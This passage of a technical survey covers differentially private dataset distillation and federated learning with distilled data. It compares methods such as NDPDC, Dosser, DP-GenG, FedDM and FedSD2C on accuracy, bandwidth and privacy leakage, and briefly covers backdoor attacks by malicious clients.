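All of these methods use the Gaussian mechanism. The distiller turns each record into a list of numbers, shrinks any list longer than a maximum length $C$ to that length, adds the lists together and adds normally distributed noise to every number in the total. For one such measurement, Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2022), in *Private Set Generation with Discriminative Information*, give the standard rule for the size of the noise:

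$$\sigma \ge \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the value used throughout this literature, the square root is about 4.8, so if $C = 1$, a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 5.

Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz add the noise to gradients. Their method, private set generation, computes a network's gradient for each real record in a random batch, clips these gradients, averages them and adds noise. It then adjusts the synthetic images until their gradient points in the same direction as the noisy average. Between these steps, the network trains only on the synthetic images, which uses no privacy budget.

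*Differentially Private Kernel Inducing Points using features from ScatterNets* (Vinaroz and Park, 2023) introduces DP-KIP, a private version of kernel inducing points. The kernel loss on each real record depends directly on the synthetic images, so its gradient shows how to change their pixels. DP-KIP clips each record's gradient, adds noise to the sum and uses the result to update the images. It keeps the labels fixed because optimising them would use more of the privacy budget. Vinaroz and Park also replaced the computationally demanding kernel of an infinitely wide network with fixed wavelet filters that run on a single graphics card.

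Zheng and Li add noise to averages. Their simpler method, LDPDC, makes each synthetic image by summing about 50 random real images from one class, adding noise and dividing by 50. It needs no neural network and runs on a cheap processor. On CIFAR-10, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 1.1, while pixel values range from −1 to 1. The synthetic images look like pure noise, but a network trained on 50 of them per class reached 25.8% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1.14$, compared with 10% for guessing.

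Their better method, NDPDC, is a private form of distribution matching. In each step it draws a random network and a random batch from each class, clips every image's features to length 1, sums them and adds noise. It then adjusts the synthetic images, which start as noise, to move their features towards the noisy total. Because each record belongs to only one class, computing noisy totals for all ten classes uses no more of the privacy budget than computing one.

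The number of values that need noise differs greatly between the methods. For CIFAR-10, the network that Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz use has about 320,000 weights, so each gradient has that many values, but the network produces only 2,048 features. Vinaroz and Park argue that DP-KIP does better than gradient matching because a distilled set has fewer values than a network. A set with one image per class is smaller than this network, but ten CIFAR-10 images per class have 307,200 pixel values, nearly as many as the network has weights, and 50 per class have over 1.5 million.

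*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve private image generators and found a similar pattern. As the privacy budget shrinks, generators that add noise to a few summary features lose less accuracy than those that add noise to gradients, and they do better at very small budgets such as $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

### The noise in an average

Suppose a class has 5,000 records, each a vector of 2,048 features clipped to length 1. The distiller sums the vectors and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every coordinate, which by the rule above gives $\varepsilon$ just under 1 for a single measurement. The noise vector has a length of about $5\sqrt{2048} \approx 226$. Dividing by 5,000 to get the mean reduces this to about 0.045. The true mean can have a length of up to 1, so the error is small.

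With 50 records, the same noise divided by 50 has a length of 4.5. That is at least 4.5 times the length of the mean, so the signal is lost. The problem is hard to avoid, because one record can make up 2% of the mean and the noise has to hide whether that record is there. A hospital with 50 cases of a rare disease would face this problem, although patients in such a small class are also the most at risk from distillation without noise.

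It is essential to average the records' features before adding noise. Vinaroz and Park considered adding noise to each record's features once and reusing the noisy features, but rejected the idea because each record would need enough noise to hide it on its own, no matter how many records there were.

Distillation also needs many measurements, and each one uses up some of the privacy budget. If the distiller measured all 5,000 records 10,000 times, the noise would have to be 100 times larger to give the same guarantee, and the error in each mean would again be 4.5. NDPDC uses less of the budget per measurement by sampling only about 50 of the 5,000 records each time. Each record is then used in about 100 measurements, and nobody knows which ones. With noise of standard deviation 1, Zheng and Li calculate a total of $\varepsilon = 6.72$ for CIFAR-10. Each noisy mean has an error of about 0.9,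 so the method relies on the errors cancelling out over thousands of steps.

The total $\varepsilon$ is much lower when classes are larger. With the same settings, it was only 0.71 on CelebA, which Zheng and Li divided into two very large classes. The smallest class determines the privacy budget for the whole dataset because its records are the most likely to be in any batch.

### Reusing the finished set

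Once the distiller has released a differentially private distilled set, anyone can use it without weakening the guarantee. This follows from the post-processing theorem, under which $F(M(\cdot))$ satisfies differential privacy whenever the procedure $M$ does, for any function $F$ that doesn't use the private data again. The recipient can train any number of networks of different designs on the set, or share it, and $\varepsilon$ stays the same. With DP-SGD, each new model trained on the real records adds to the total privacy loss. Ten models with $\varepsilon = 1$ each could have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 10, though tighter accounting gives a lower total.

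The theorem doesn't cover using the real records again. If a hospital distils its records every month with $\varepsilon = 1$ each time, the total privacy loss over a year could reach $\varepsilon = 12$ for patients who stay in the data throughout.

The distiller can't start from real images either, because the proof covers only the noisy measurements and the starting images would reach the recipient without added noise. Starting images were also the ones that leaked in Zhao and Zhang's audit. The distiller could add noise to the starting images first, but Vinaroz and Park point out that this uses extra privacy budget and that the amount of noise needed is hard to bound. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixels from −1 to 1 can be a distance of 111 apart, so by a rough calculation, hiding a single image at $\varepsilon = 1$ would take noise of over 500 per pixel, which would erase the image. The distiller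 can safely start from random noise or outside images instead.

### Measuring less often

NDPDC and private set generation take a new noisy measurement for every update of the synthetic images. They must therefore either stop before the images are finished or add more noise to each measurement so that they can take more of them. *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (Zheng, Dasu and colleagues, 2025) separates the measurements from the image updates with a method called Dosser.

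In the sampling stage, Dosser takes 10,000 noisy feature averages per class. It saves each one with the random network that produced it and the random seed for any cropping or colour changes. In the optimisation stage, it picks a saved average at random, passes the synthetic images through the same network with the same changes, and adjusts them to match. It does this 200,000 times, so it uses each saved average about 20 times. This reuse doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and ten images per class, separating the two stages was enough to raise accuracy from 41.7% to 47.7%.

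Dosser also tries to measure fewer numbers. Many features of a random network say little about what is in the picture, but the noise affects them all equally. Dosser therefore passes a set of auxiliary images through each random network and uses principal component analysis to find the 500 directions in which their features vary most. It then measures the private features only in those directions. If $D$ is the original number of features, $d$ the reduced number, $s$ the noise in each coordinate of the mean $\mu$, and $P$ the matrix of chosen directions, the expected squared errors are roughly

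$$s^2 D \quad\text{without projection, and}\quad s^2 d + \|\mu - PP^\top\mu\|^2 \quad\text{with it.}$$

This leaves out some smaller terms in their theorem. The last term is the part of the mean that lies outside the chosen directions, which projection discards. In the example with 5,000 records, reducing 2,048 features to 500 cuts the length of the noise from 0.045 to 0.022, but the error falls only if the discarded part is shorter than about 0.04. With 50 records, the noise falls from 4.5 to 2.2, so projection always helps, though the noise is still larger than the signal. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues also found that projection reduced the error when there was a lot of noise and could increase it when there was little.

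The theory doesn't explain why accuracy was also much higher when they kept all 2,048 directions than when they skipped this stage. They suggest that this concentrates the signal in fewer coordinates. But keeping all the directions only rotates the features, which changes neither the distances between them nor the distribution of the noise, so some other part of the stage must be helping.

### Starting from privately generated images

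Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DP-GENG*, use a private image generator to provide better starting images and better networks. Their method, DP-GenG, has five steps:

1. A generator pretrained on outside images produces 50,000 pictures resembling the private ones. For CIFAR-10, the generator is PE, which refines its pictures using noisy votes based on the private records.
2. DP-GenG groups these pictures by their features, selects a varied sample and packs several into each starting image.
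3. It trains 20 networks on the generated pictures. This costs no further budget, and the trained networks extract more useful features than random ones.
4. It matches the features of the distilled images to those of the real records, with clipping and noise, over 2,000 rounds.
5. During matching, an "expert" network keeps each image recognisable as a member of its class. The expert trains on the generated pictures first and then on the real records with DP-SGD.

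Generating the pictures, matching the features and training the expert all use the real records, so they share the budget. Shi and colleagues measure each stage's cost by a number $\mu$, which here is a measure of privacy loss and not a mean. The costs combine as

$$\mu_{\text{total}}^2 = \mu_{\text{generation}}^2 + \mu_{\text{matching}}^2 + \mu_{\text{expert}}^2.$$

A total privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 10$ corresponds to $\mu_{\text{total}} = 2$. The generator gets $\mu = 0.27$, matching 1.48 and the expert 1.30, so the generator accounts for about 2% of the squared total. It needs little because it could already produce realistic images. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, this split gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a nearly equal split.

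Shi and colleagues chose the division by searching for noise levels at which the generated images were realistic enough and the expert was accurate enough. If they measured either on the private records, the search added to the privacy loss, but their proof counts only the three stages.

The starting images affect accuracy a good deal. Matching from a random start gave 53.2%, while starting from generated pictures gave 60.8%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the pictures' realism. Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz had found the opposite when they restricted their synthetic images to what an image generator could produce. The images looked better, but with ten per class, accuracy on FashionMNIST fell from 75.6% to 70.2%. A realistic start probably helps as long as the optimiser is free to move away from it.

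### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

The first table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, of small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The first five rows come from Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, and the others from Zheng, Dasu and colleagues.

| Training data or method | Images per class | $\varepsilon$ | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real images | 6,000 | None | 99.6 | 93.5 |
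| DP-SGD on all real images | 6,000 | 10 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| DP-MERF, a private generator | 6,000 | 10 | 85.7 | 72.4 |
| Random real images | 10 | None | 93.6 | 74.4 |
| Private set generation | 10 | 10 | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| Private set generation | 10 | 1 | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| NDPDC | 10 | 1 | 93.1 | 77.7 |
| Dosser | 10 | 1 | 95.3 | 81.6 |
| Distribution matching | 10 | None | 97.8 | 84.6 |

On these easy images, Dosser at $\varepsilon = 1$ comes within about three percentage points of the accuracy of non-private distribution matching, and most of the remaining accuracy loss on FashionMNIST comes from distillation itself. DP-SGD can do better than the table shows. Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz cite earlier work that privately trained an MNIST classifier to over 98% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1.2$.

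DP-KIP is missing because its reported results conflict. Vinaroz and Park report 94.5% accuracy on MNIST with ten images per class and $\varepsilon = 1$, while Zheng, Dasu and colleagues report 25.8% for the same method, and neither group explains the difference. The second group also reports 9.5% on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, which is no better than guessing and suggests that something went wrong in their runs. The original figures are odd too, because the distilled FashionMNIST images gave 83.3% with the kernel they were made for and 88.0% with an ordinary network, whereas moving from a kernel to a network usually lowers accuracy.

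The next table covers CIFAR-10. The Dosser and distribution matching results come from Zheng, Dasu and colleagues, and the rest from Shi and colleagues. The last row has no privacy budget, so its figures appear twice.

| Method | Outside data or model | $\varepsilon=1$, 10 IPC | $\varepsilon=1$, 50 IPC | $\varepsilon=10$, 10 IPC | $\varepsilon=10$, 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE, a private generator | Pretrained generator | 25.0 | 37.7 | 29.8 | 42.1 |
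| Private set generation | None | 33.7 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 47.2 |
| NDPDC | None | 39.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 53.9 |
| Dosser without projection | None | 47.7 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| Dosser | Stable Diffusion | 50.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| DP-GenG | Pretrained generator | 53.5 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Distribution matching, not private | None | 52.1 | 60.6 | 52.1 | 60.6 |

Some private sets do better here than the non-private one, but this doesn't show that privacy leaves accuracy unharmed, because the comparison is uneven. Dosser and DP-GenG both pack several pictures into each stored image, while the distribution matching baseline is the standard version without packing. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues emphasise that Dosser comes within 1.5 points of this baseline at $\varepsilon = 1$ with ten images per class. Without packing, Dosser reached 44.2%, so the fair gap is 7.9 points.

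Adding more images to the distilled set helps only up to a point. When Zheng and Li raised the number of images per class from 10 to 50 at a fixed budget, NDPDC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.9% to 52.7%. Going from 100 to 200 made no difference. They think the noisy measurements contain a limited amount of information, which 100 images per class are enough to hold.

CIFAR-100 is much harder because it has only 500 real images per class. At $\varepsilon = 10$ with 50 images per class, DP-GenG reached 32.3% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for distribution matching without privacy. By Shi and colleagues' formula, the noise in each CIFAR-100 average is about eight times as large as in CIFAR-10 with the same budget for matching.

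DP-SGD remains the better choice for someone who needs only one model. On CIFAR-10, the earlier DP-SGD models that Carlini and colleagues cited were about as accurate at $\varepsilon = 2$ as DP-GenG is at $\varepsilon = 10$ with 50 images per class. Private generators also do much better when they can produce large datasets. In Gong and colleagues' benchmark, a privately fine-tuned Stable Diffusion gave 65.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Private distillation is most useful when the recipient needs data and the dataset has to be small.

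Zheng and Li distilled a census dataset into 100 synthetic records at $\varepsilon = 1$, and a model trained on these predicted whether a person had a high income with 79.2% accuracy. Always guessing "low" would be nearly as accurate, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The budget $\varepsilon$ covers the private records but not the data used to train an outside model. For CIFAR-10, Dosser takes its auxiliary images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on billions of pictures from the web. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues say that this training data contains nothing related to CIFAR-10, but it is hard to be sure because CIFAR-10 also came from the web. When they instead used a generator trained privately on CIFAR-10, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ was 47.8% with ten images per class, almost the same as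 with no auxiliary images.

For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they always trained the auxiliary generator privately, using part of the privacy budget. The main text allocates 20% of $\varepsilon$ to the generator, but the appendix recommends 80%, so it's unclear which split produced the published results.

Outside pretrained models may help less with hospital data than with everyday photographs. Gong and colleagues found that pretraining improves private generators only when the public images are similar enough to the private ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DP-GenG does worse without a suitable pretrained generator. DP-GenG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.5% to 56.4% when the simpler DP-MERF replaced PE.

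Tuning can also use privacy budget that isn't counted. Gong and colleagues criticise the common practice of choosing the best classifier by its accuracy on the private test images, which breaks the privacy guarantee and inflates the results. At $\varepsilon = 1$, average accuracy fell by 4.5 points when they chose classifiers using synthetic images instead, and by 1.3 points when they used real images and added noise to the scores. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose how to divide their privacy budget, so their tuning may also have used privacy budget that wasn't counted.

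The noise level itself can leak information if it depends on the data. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) extends private distillation to medical models that have no gradients. It estimates a gradient for each synthetic record by making small changes and measuring their effect, then clips it and adds noise. But it keeps the noise no stronger than the signal, so the noise level depends on the patients' records, and a valid privacy proof has to account for that. The proof also has to account for one patient affecting the gradients of all the synthetic records at once, which clipping each gradient separately doesn't prevent.

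These guarantees usually protect one record, but one patient may have many. In the stomach X-ray study by Li, Togo and colleagues, 200 patients supplied about 136,000 training patches, an average of about 680 each. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per patch could weaken to $\varepsilon = 680$ for a whole patient, which offers essentially no protection. To protect patients, the hospital would have to clip each person's total contribution and average over 200 people instead of 136,000 patches. With the 2,048 features and noise of the earlier example, the error in that average would have a length of about 1.1, which is more than the signal's maximum possible length.

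## What happens when federated clients send distilled data?

Federated learning normally works by averaging models. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the usual method, the server weights each client's model by its number of records:

$$w^{r+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k^{r}.$$

Here $w_k^r$ are the weights from client $k$ in round $r$, $n_k$ is its number of records and $n$ is the total. This works well if the clients hold similar data. If they don't, each model drifts towards its own client's classes. *DYNAFED* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tracked three such clients on CIFAR-10. Each client's loss fell almost to zero during local training, but some clients' losses rose sharply after the server averaged the models.

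A server that received a few synthetic images of every class could train on all the classes together. Sending the images might also use less bandwidth than sending model weights. Researchers usually test this by randomly splitting an ordinary dataset among simulated clients, using a number $\alpha$ to control how evenly each class is spread. At $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly all the images of a class go to one client.

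### Synthetic data that encodes one model update

*FedSynth* (Hu, Goetz and colleagues, 2022) uses synthetic data only to compress the upload. Each client trains the server's current model on a few small synthetic batches, measures the trained model's loss on its real data and adjusts the batches to lower that loss, then uploads them. The server has the same starting weights, so it can repeat the training, recover the client's model and average it with the others.

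The batches work only for those weights and must be used in order. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split among 1,000 clients, using ten synthetic images one at a time led to 56.5% accuracy, while using all ten in a single batch, which allows only one training step, led to 11.9%.

Hu and colleagues compared FedSynth with random masking, which sends a random part of the update. When uploads were 5.8 times smaller than the model, FedSynth reached 68.6% accuracy on FEMNIST and masking 68.2%, against 69.3% without compression. When they were 11.6 times smaller, FedSynth fell to 63.3% and masking only to 67.3%. In a rare test on text, predicting the next word of Reddit posts, shrinking the upload by a factor of just 1.3 reduced FedSynth's accuracy from 14.2% to 8.9%, though masking did slightly worse. FedSynth also doesn't address drift, since the server still averages models.

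Zhou and colleagues proposed a one-shot version in 2020, in which clients send such a sequence only once. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues note in *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025) that an eavesdropper without the matching weights can't reproduce the model. The server has those weights, so this doesn't protect against a curious server.

### FedDM: new images every round

In *FedDM*, the server trains on the clients' images instead of averaging their models. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FedDM*, start each round by sending the current weights $w_r$ to every client. The client picks ten random real images from each class it holds and adjusts them by distribution matching for 1,000 steps. It uses networks close to the current one, with weights $w$ at most a distance of 5 from $w_r$, and minimises for each class

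$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\big\|\bar h_w(T_k) - \bar h_w(S_k)\big\|^2 + \big\|\bar z_w(T_k) - \bar z_w(S_k)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $T_k$ and $S_k$ are the client's real and synthetic images, $\bar h_w$ is their average feature list and $\bar z_w$ the average of the network's final outputs. The server pools the images from all the clients and trains the global model on them for 500 epochs, keeping it within the same distance of $w_r$. Then it sends out the new weights, and the clients distil again.

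A gradient gives the server a direction to move from the current weights $w_r$, but not how far it can move before that direction stops reducing the loss. With a small distilled dataset, the server can recompute the loss at any nearby weights, so it can take many steps before communicating with the clients again. Making images that only need to work near $w_r$ is also easier than making images that work for any network.

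The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, a small convolutional network and 20 rounds. Upload sizes are averages per client per round, counting four bytes per number.

| $\alpha$ | Best rival method (%) | FedDM (%) | Model upload | FedDM upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 1.28 MB | 1.07 MB |
| 0.1 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 1.28 MB | 0.54 MB |
| 0.01 | 40.3 | 63.8 | 1.28 MB | 0.18 MB |

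The last row leaves out FedAvg. The paper reports 57.32% for it at both $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which is probably a misprint, since the other three rivals lost 17 to 29 points. If the number is right, FedDM's lead at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 6.5 points instead of 23.5.

Xiong and colleagues also had the clients send the same number of real images at $\alpha = 0.5$, which gave 68.7%, one point less than the distilled images. So about 2.5 points of FedDM's 3.5-point lead over the best rival seem to come from giving the server images from every client, and about one point from optimising them. Sending real images is only an option for clients that are allowed to share them.

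### How much bandwidth does it save?

A hundred CIFAR images contain $100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 307{,}200$ numbers. Whether that is a small upload depends on what it replaces:

| Upload | Numbers | Size at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels | 307,200 | 1.2 MB |
| Small three-layer network | 320,010 | 1.3 MB |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | about 45 MB |
| 100 colour images, 224 by 224 pixels | 15,052,800 | 60 MB |

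Sending images instead of weights barely reduces the upload for the small network. For ResNet-18, it makes the upload about 36 times smaller, but only if the images are small. The earlier figure of 0.3 MB for such images assumes one byte per colour value, but a client could also shrink the weights by storing them at lower precision.

Upload size also depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.5$, FedDM's clients sent only five images per class, but their uploads were twice the size of the model (4.0 MB against 2.0 MB). More skewed data makes the uploads smaller because each client holds fewer classes.

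FedDM also does not reduce downloads, since every client needs the new weights in every round. With ResNet-18, a round of ordinary averaging moves about 90 MB per client, counting both upload and download, and FedDM would cut this roughly in half. To save much more, the clients have to communicate less often.

### FedSD2C: sending data once

Zhang, Liu and Wang (2024), in *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication*, let each client upload just once. Their method, FedSD2C, uses an autoencoder to turn images into short codes and back. The server hands out the autoencoder in advance. By default it is the public one from Stable Diffusion. The rest goes as follows:

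1. Each client trains a model on its own data for 200 epochs.
2. It cuts every real image into random crops, keeps the crop that its model classifies best, and then keeps the 50 best crops in each class.
3. It disguises the crops. A Fourier transform separates an image into phases, which hold most of the recognisable shapes, and amplitudes, which hold lower-level detail. The client keeps the phases and mixes the amplitudes with those of another image or noise, which gets 80% of the weight.
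4. It encodes the disguised crops and adjusts the codes for 50 steps, until the decoded images produce nearly the same average features in its model as the original crops did.
5. It uploads the codes, with soft labels from its own model. The server decodes the images from all the clients and trains a new model to reproduce the labels.

The rival one-shot methods upload each client's model, and the server trains a generator to invent images from those models. Zhang and colleagues tested ten clients with ResNet-18, at $\alpha = 0.1$ for the first two datasets and with a natural division among real users for OpenImage. These are the accuracies in per cent:

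| Dataset | Best rival | FedSD2C | Undisguised crops | All real data in one place | FedSD2C upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 38.4 | 47.5 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 0.5 MB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10.3 | 26.8 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 2.1 MB |
| OpenImage | 14.9 | 22.7 | – | 34.2 | 2.0 MB |

The rivals' uploads were 44 MB each. The FedSD2C sizes leave out the autoencoder, which clients can download once and reuse. FedSD2C clearly beat its rivals here, but on ImageNette it reached barely half the accuracy of training on all the data. Sending the original crops instead of the distilled versions would have given 13 points higher accuracy on ImageNette, so distillation makes the upload smaller and less recognisable but not more informative. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, FedSD2C scored 44.7% against the best rival's 53.3%, and it needed 500 per class to overtake that rival.

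A single upload makes most sense when the clients differ a lot. *FedPix* (Zhao, Sun et al., 2026) compared FedSD2C with FedAvg on CIFAR-10. At $\alpha = 0.01$, FedSD2C reached 29.9% accuracy, while FedAvg reached 11.1%, which is about chance level. At $\alpha = 0.3$, FedAvg did better, with 60.7% against 42.0% for FedSD2C.

### DynaFed: distilling on the server

DynaFed, the method of Pi and colleagues, doesn't change what the clients do. For the first 20 rounds, the server runs ordinary FedAvg and saves the global model after each round. It then uses this trajectory of saved models to learn a synthetic dataset. The images start as noise, and the server adjusts them and their labels so that a network that starts from a saved model and trains on them should end up close to the model saved five rounds later. In each later round, the server averages the clients' models as before and fine-tunes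 the result on the synthetic set, which never needs updating.

The early global models are poor, but all the clients' data influences the direction in which they move, and the synthetic images capture some of that influence. With 80 clients, 40% of them active in each round, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 39.3% to 65.5% at $\alpha = 0.01$. The gain was smaller at $\alpha = 0.16$, from 69.7% to 74.7%. About 150 synthetic images gave most of the benefit.

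Clients still upload whole models, so each round requires as much communication as before, but training takes fewer rounds. DynaFed reached 45% accuracy after 22 rounds, almost as soon as it began using the synthetic set, while FedAvg needed 132.

Pi and colleagues argue that the method raises no privacy concerns because it uses only the global models. The server learns nothing that it couldn't work out from those models, but the models themselves aren't necessarily private. Their other evidence is that the synthetic images look unrecognisable, but the paper reports no attack on them. If the clients had trained with differential privacy, the guarantee would also cover the synthetic set, by the post-processing theorem.

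### Do separately distilled sets add up?

FedSD2C and similar methods assume that a server can pool the clients' distilled sets and train on the result. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (Li, Ogawa and Haseyama, 2026) shows that this approach can fail even if every client distils its data perfectly.

Their simplest case has one weight and a loss shaped like a parabola with curvature $a$. A training step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. If a distilled set is to do the work of two steps in one, its curvature $g$ must satisfy $1 - \eta g = (1 - \eta a)^2$, which gives

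$$g = 2a - \eta a^2.$$

Suppose two clients have curvatures 1 and 3 and the same minimum, and $\eta = 0.1$. Their perfect distilled sets have curvatures 1.9 and 5.1, which average 3.5. The pooled real data has curvature 2, so a perfect distilled set for it would have curvature 3.6. One step on the combined sets leaves 65% of the distance to the minimum, while two steps on the real data leave 64%. The gap comes from the squared term, because averaging two squares isn't the same as squaring an average. The gap disappears if the clients' curvatures are equal.

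This effect was a minor part of the problem in practice. Li and colleagues split CIFAR-10 between two sources and trained synthetic sets to imitate two training steps on real data. When the sources were strongly skewed, the combined errors from imperfect distillation were 13 to 24 times as large as the theoretical effect.

They also used ordinary distribution matching to distill ten images per class from each of the two sources, then compared the pooled images with a set of the same total size distilled from all the data at once. Distilling jointly improved accuracy by 5.3 to 5.9 points, however different the two sources were. The gain was 6.6 points when both separate sets were distilled from the same full dataset, so differences between clients can't be the main reason for it. More likely, two sets made independently contain much of the same information, while a joint set has room for more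 variety. For the most skewed split, part of the gain also came from dividing the images differently among the classes.

A further 2,000 steps of joint distillation on the pooled set recovered only 0.4 of the 6.6 points lost. The loss was smaller on ResNet-18, where joint distillation gained 1.8 to 3.4 points. These experiments cover only two sources, and the accuracy results cover only one distillation method. FedDM may lose less accuracy because its clients distil again in every round, but Xiong and colleagues don't compare it with joint distillation.

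Arazzi and colleagues avoid the problem by having all the clients work on one shared set. The server sends the clients random images. Each client adjusts them by gradient matching on its own data and returns its version, and the server averages the versions pixel by pixel. They repeat this until accuracy stops improving. This produces a distilled set instead of a model, and with five clients the set was nearly as good as one distilled centrally. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, accuracy was 43.7%, against 44.3% for the central version. The largest loss was on traffic signs with 50 images per class, where accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.1%. However, all the clients had similar data, so the test doesn't cover the non-IID data that makes federated learning difficult.

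### The work falls on the clients

A phone or a small clinic may not have the computing power to distil its data. In FedDM, each client makes 1,000 updates to its images per round, or 20,000 over the 20 rounds. FedSD2C takes 0.4 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a powerful graphics card, or under seven minutes for 1,000 images, on top of the 200 epochs of local training. On medical images, FedSD2C needed 1,000 steps per image instead of 50, which would raise the time for 1,000 images to over two hours.

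This is one of Zhao and colleagues' two main criticisms of federated condensation. The other is that the synthetic images stay too similar to the real ones. They measured both on CIFAR-10, with ten clients and $\alpha = 0.5$. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Client time (seconds) | Similarity to the real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 66.0 | 1,223 | – |
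| FedDM | 45.1 | 2,479 | 0.96 |
| FedSD2C | 44.2 | 493 | 0.30 |
| FedPix | 65.6 | 49 | 0.24 |

The same paper proposes FedPix as an alternative. Each client passes every image once through a small encoder trained by the server, then uploads the shrunken, distorted result. This isn't distillation, and it sends the server a trace of every record.

The complaint about computing time applies to FedDM, which took twice as long as FedAvg, but not to FedSD2C, which took less than half as long because it needs only one round. The accuracy figures are harder to trust. Xiong and colleagues reported 69.7% for FedDM with the same number of clients and the same $\alpha$. Zhao and colleagues stopped training as soon as a round improved accuracy by less than 1%, which may have ended FedDM's runs early.

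### What a curious server can learn

If the similarity of 0.96 is typical, it is alarming, because the server would be seeing the clients' pictures. FedDM's images start as real photographs, and in this test they differed from the originals by only about 3% of the brightness range. Xiong and colleagues had described their images as illegible, so the two groups probably ran the method with different settings. A client can't rely on the optimiser to hide a photograph, and Zhao and Zhang had found in earlier tests that the starting images were the ones that leaked.

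FedSD2C also starts from real images. Zhang and colleagues ran an improved version of LiRA against the crops that a client had selected, which are its most exposed records. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 20.1% of them from a model trained on the client's upload, compared with 22.8% for methods that upload the client's model. They conclude that FedSD2C is no riskier than sharing a model, which seems fair, but it is barely safer. They also argue that someone who intercepts the codes wouldn't know how to decode them, but the decoder is public by default, and a curious server has it anyway.

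Both papers offer a version with noise and refer to differential privacy, but neither guarantee holds as described. In FedDM's published algorithm, the client clips the average gradient of a whole batch, but adds only as much noise as it would need if it had clipped each record's gradient separately. With a batch of 256 images, the noise could be hundreds of times too weak. The noise also doesn't cover the real photographs that the synthetic images start from. For FedSD2C, Zhang and colleagues report 22.9% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 26.8% without noise. But they add noise only while adjusting the codes. The choice of crops, the starting codes and the soft labels all depend on real records without any noise, so the $\varepsilon$ doesn't apply to what the client sends. Even a correct version would have trouble, because each client has to hide its records in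 averages over its own small classes.

In the shared-set method of Arazzi and colleagues, the server never receives a client's finished images, but it can try to work backwards from the changes. It invents a batch of images, simulates the client's distillation step on them and adjusts them until the simulated change matches the real one. Arazzi and colleagues made this attack easier by assuming that the server knows the client's starting weights and by simplifying the network.

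The squared difference between the real and reconstructed images was 0.25 for handwritten digits and 0.80 for CIFAR-10. If the images were normalised in the usual way, a plain grey picture would score about 1 and an unrelated photo about 2. On that scale, the attack recovered a good deal from the digits but little from the CIFAR-10 photos, on average.

As a defence, each client moves part of every label's probability to a few randomly chosen other classes, so the server no longer has the exact labels the client used. The differences rose to between 1.6 and 2.0, and accuracy changed by about one point at most. The defence has "differential privacy" in its name, but its $\varepsilon$ is the share of probability moved, not a privacy budget, and the paper doesn't prove a privacy guarantee. The tested attack adjusted only the images, so a server that also searched for the labels might do better.

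### Malicious clients

Arazzi and colleagues also tested clients that try to plant a backdoor in the shared set. They used Doorping, an attack by Liu and colleagues that runs during distillation, and gave the attacker control of $(z-1)/2$ of the $z$ clients, such as one of three or two of five. The attack worked with three clients. Its success rate generally fell as the number of clients grew, and with ten clients it was much lower on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

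They conclude that the method is robust with enough clients and call three unusually few for federated learning. Three may be unusually few for phones, but three hospitals could easily form a consortium. The clients also had similar data, so the honest ones could move every class of the shared images back towards normal. If only one client holds a certain class, no other client can correct its changes to that class.

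Averaging the images probably weakens the attack, because it mixes each malicious change with the honest clients' changes. FedDM and FedSD2C don't average the images. Their servers pool them and train on them directly, so a malicious client's images would reach the model unaltered, though neither paper tests this.

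## Can distilled data replace stored examples in continual learning?

In the usual form of replay, which *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) sets out, a task's data never comes back in full once the task ends, and the learner can return to it only through a small random sample. While learning a new task, the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}}(\theta),$$

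where $\lambda$ sets how much the stored examples count. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for continual learning, describes the size of the memory as a trade-off between storage, privacy risk and accuracy.

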